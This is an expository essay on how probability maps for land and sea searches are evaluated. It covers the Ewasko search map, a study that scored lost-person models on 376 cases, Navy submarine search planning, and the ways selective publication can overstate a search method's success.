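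The official search ended after about a week, but volunteers kept searching for years. Schultze (2022), in *Bill Ewasko Can Rest Peacefully Now*, counts at least 91 volunteer searches. Tom Mahood, a former mountain rescuer, led many of them and published the GPS tracks. He also worked on a probability map with Kim Rossmo, a criminologist, and Lorie Velarde, a police mapping specialist. Texas State University's *Dr. Kim Rossmo* lists their 2019 article, *Optimizing wilderness search and rescue*, and Rossmo's 2023 follow-up on the outcome.

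Mahood describes the map in OtherHand's *A Bayesian Approach to Looking for Bill Ewasko, August 2018* (2018). It had no scenarios and no scenario weights. Velarde divided the area into just over 300,000 cells, each 100 feet on a side, which makes about 108 square miles. Each cell got three factors:

- a number that fell with the cell's distance from the 10.6-mile ring
- the share of the cell that had coverage from Ewasko's phone company
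- the share of the cell that no searcher had passed within 50 feet of

The map showed the product of the three factors, rescaled to sum to 100%. Mahood warned that he had argued for these factors himself and that they reflected his own views about which clues mattered.

In February 2022, backpackers who had left the trail for a better view of the sunset found Ewasko's remains on a hill. eukaryote places them very close to the phone ring, a mile from a road and about seven miles from his car, though the Charley Project's *William Michael Ewasko* gives ten miles. Either way, the map's main factor favored roughly the right area, but that alone doesn't show how the map cell containing his remains ranked among the 300,000.

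The body lay well outside the most heavily searched zone. This doesn't count against the 2018 map, in which searched ground had a probability of zero, so the map's probability also lay outside that zone. One commenter on eukaryote's post nevertheless took the find as a case of something not being where it was most likely to be.

The map left out how far lost hikers usually get from their starting point. Ewasko had gone farther than at least three quarters of hikers lost in dry mountains, so including it would have lowered the map's probability for the place where he lay. But in most cases, leaving it out would make the map worse.

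The third factor was risky because the map treated everything within 50 feet of a search track as cleared, while according to Schultze, a searcher would basically have had to walk right up to Ewasko to see him. Searchers seem to have come within a football field or two of him, too far away to erase his cell from the map, but a track 40 feet from his body could have erased it permanently.

The map also gave no probability to Ewasko being outside its boundary. As searches kept failing, some volunteers began to suspect that he had left the park, and Adam Marsland, one of the most thorough investigators, for a while thought this quite likely. Each failed search did make it more probable, but by less than searchers would think if they overestimated their chance of spotting a body among rocks.

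### Maps for 376 lost people

Land searches happen often enough for researchers to test maps on many cases. *Evaluating Lost Person Behavior Models* (Sava, Twardy and colleagues, 2015) scored three kinds of map on 376 cases: 199 from Yosemite, 89 from New York and 88 from Arizona. Each map covered a square 25 kilometers on a side, centered on the point from which search planning began.

The first kind of map shows rings at the distances within which searchers have found 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of similar people. The second shows how many ridges separate each place from the starting point, since people tend to stay within one drainage basin. The third combines the two methods.

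Sava and colleagues used a score that Rossmo had devised for crime maps. If r is the share of the area ranked above the true place, counting half of any ties, then

R = (0.5 − r) / 0.5

A perfect map scores 1, random maps average 0 and the worst possible map scores −1. The first map in the example above, with an r of 8%, scores 0.84.

| Map | Average R | Average area ranked above the person | Arizona | New York | Yosemite |
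|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | 0.78 | 11% | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Ridges | 0.61 | 19% | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Combined | 0.81 | 10% | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The rings ignore the terrain and still do well, mainly because most lost people don't go far. By the article's formula, a score of 0.78 means that 89% of the map ranked below the true location. The article's conclusion understates this result when it says that the rings eliminated over 75% of the search area.

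The combined map's advantage over the rings is small but statistically significant. Some of it may not be real, because the counts behind the combined map seem to come largely from the same cases that tested it, while the rings came from tables published in 2008. A single case can reveal little, because scores varied from case to case with a standard deviation of about 0.4, judging by the confidence interval for the rings. That is roughly 16 times the difference between the two averages.

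None of these maps uses scenario weights. The rings are frequencies from past cases, so a team's weighted scenarios ought to beat them. The researchers ran a public website, MapScore, where anyone could upload a map for an old case and learn its score. They hoped that people would submit subjective maps too, but the site shut down because few people used it, and it never became a test of planners' judgment.

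Newer models simulate the lost person instead of drawing rings. *Predictive Probability Density Mapping for Search and Rescue Using An Agent-Based Approach* (2024) simulates walkers with different psychological profiles crossing real landscapes, and reports promising results against historical cases. Such models have many settings, and, as Sava and colleagues point out, modelers hardly ever have a record of a lost person's route to use for fitting. Good scores on cases not used for fitting would therefore be stronger evidence for a model than a realistic simulation.

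### The Navy's side-by-side comparison

The closest thing to a controlled trial of computer search planning comes from the hunt for Soviet submarines in the 1970s. When the Navy's long-range hydrophones detected one, an aircraft dropped a field of floating listening devices to find it again. Stone and his colleagues wrote a program that planned a sequence of these flights in the Pacific.

For a time, the Navy used both the program and its old manual planning. Stone says in Samuelson's profile that the detection probability was about twice as high with the program. Under an exponential detection function, a manual planner would need about 2.3 times as much flying to raise the probability from, for example, 0.2 to 0.4.

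Improvements in equipment are unlikely to explain the difference, because both methods were in use during the same period. But Stone doesn't mention random assignment. If crews used the program more often when the hydrophones had given them a precise position, they would have found more submarines on those flights even if the program didn't help. Stone also doesn't give the number of flights. The difference could easily be luck if it was four detections in ten flights against two in ten, but not if it was 40 in 100 against 20 in 100.

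The result covers the whole program, including how it divided the search effort, and the targets were moving submarines that had just been detected. It is good evidence for planning with a computer but little evidence about whether analysts can choose sensible weights for a wreck. The work was finished by about 1981, but Stone didn't collect it until 2016, in a book with two co-authors.

### Which maps people get to see

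Published searches may overstate how often the method works, because a company that spends a summer failing to find a minor wreck has little reason to publish its probability map. Suppose planners use the method in 20 searches and find the object in ten. If they write up nine of the successes and two of the failures, the published success rate is 82%, while the actual rate is 50%. Metron's *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft, Ships, and People* lists the *Scorpion*, the *Central America* and Air France 447 as successful searches. The failure to find Flight 370 is well known because that search drew worldwide attention.

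*Spatial Search and Bayes Theorem* (2023) attributes the difference between successful and failed searches partly to luck, because the real searches that succeeded happened to start close to the object. But a good map is supposed to make searchers start close to the object, so starting there isn't pure luck. Telling luck from skill would take many searches, including those nobody wrote up.

Even in a successful search, something other than the map could usually have led searchers to the object, such as the fisherman's sighting at Palomares. To judge how much the map helped, analysts have to estimate how long the search would have taken without it.

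Equipment also tends to improve during a long search, which makes the last map used look better than it is. This matters less for Air France 447, because searchers had already used three underwater vehicles in the unsuccessful search of 2010.

Analysts who make several maps and show only the best one are more likely to look accurate by luck. A random ranking has a 10% chance of placing the true cell in the top tenth of the area. With two independent random rankings, the chance that at least one does so is 19%.

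The Air France 447 analysts published two final maps, a standard one that used their own probabilities for the beacons and one that assumed the beacons were dead. If the surface search is left out and the drift distribution again adds nothing, the standard map scores 0.9 bits and the dead-beacon map 2.3. This means the standard map gave the wreck's location about twice the probability that a blank map did, and the dead-beacon map gave it almost five times. Readers who saw only the dead-beacon map would overestimate how well the analysts' own probabilities had done.

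Publishing a map before anyone finds the object prevents this kind of selection. The French investigators put the analysts' study online on 20 January 2011, ten weeks before sonar found the wreck. Mahood posted the Ewasko map for anyone to download more than three years before the backpackers left the trail.
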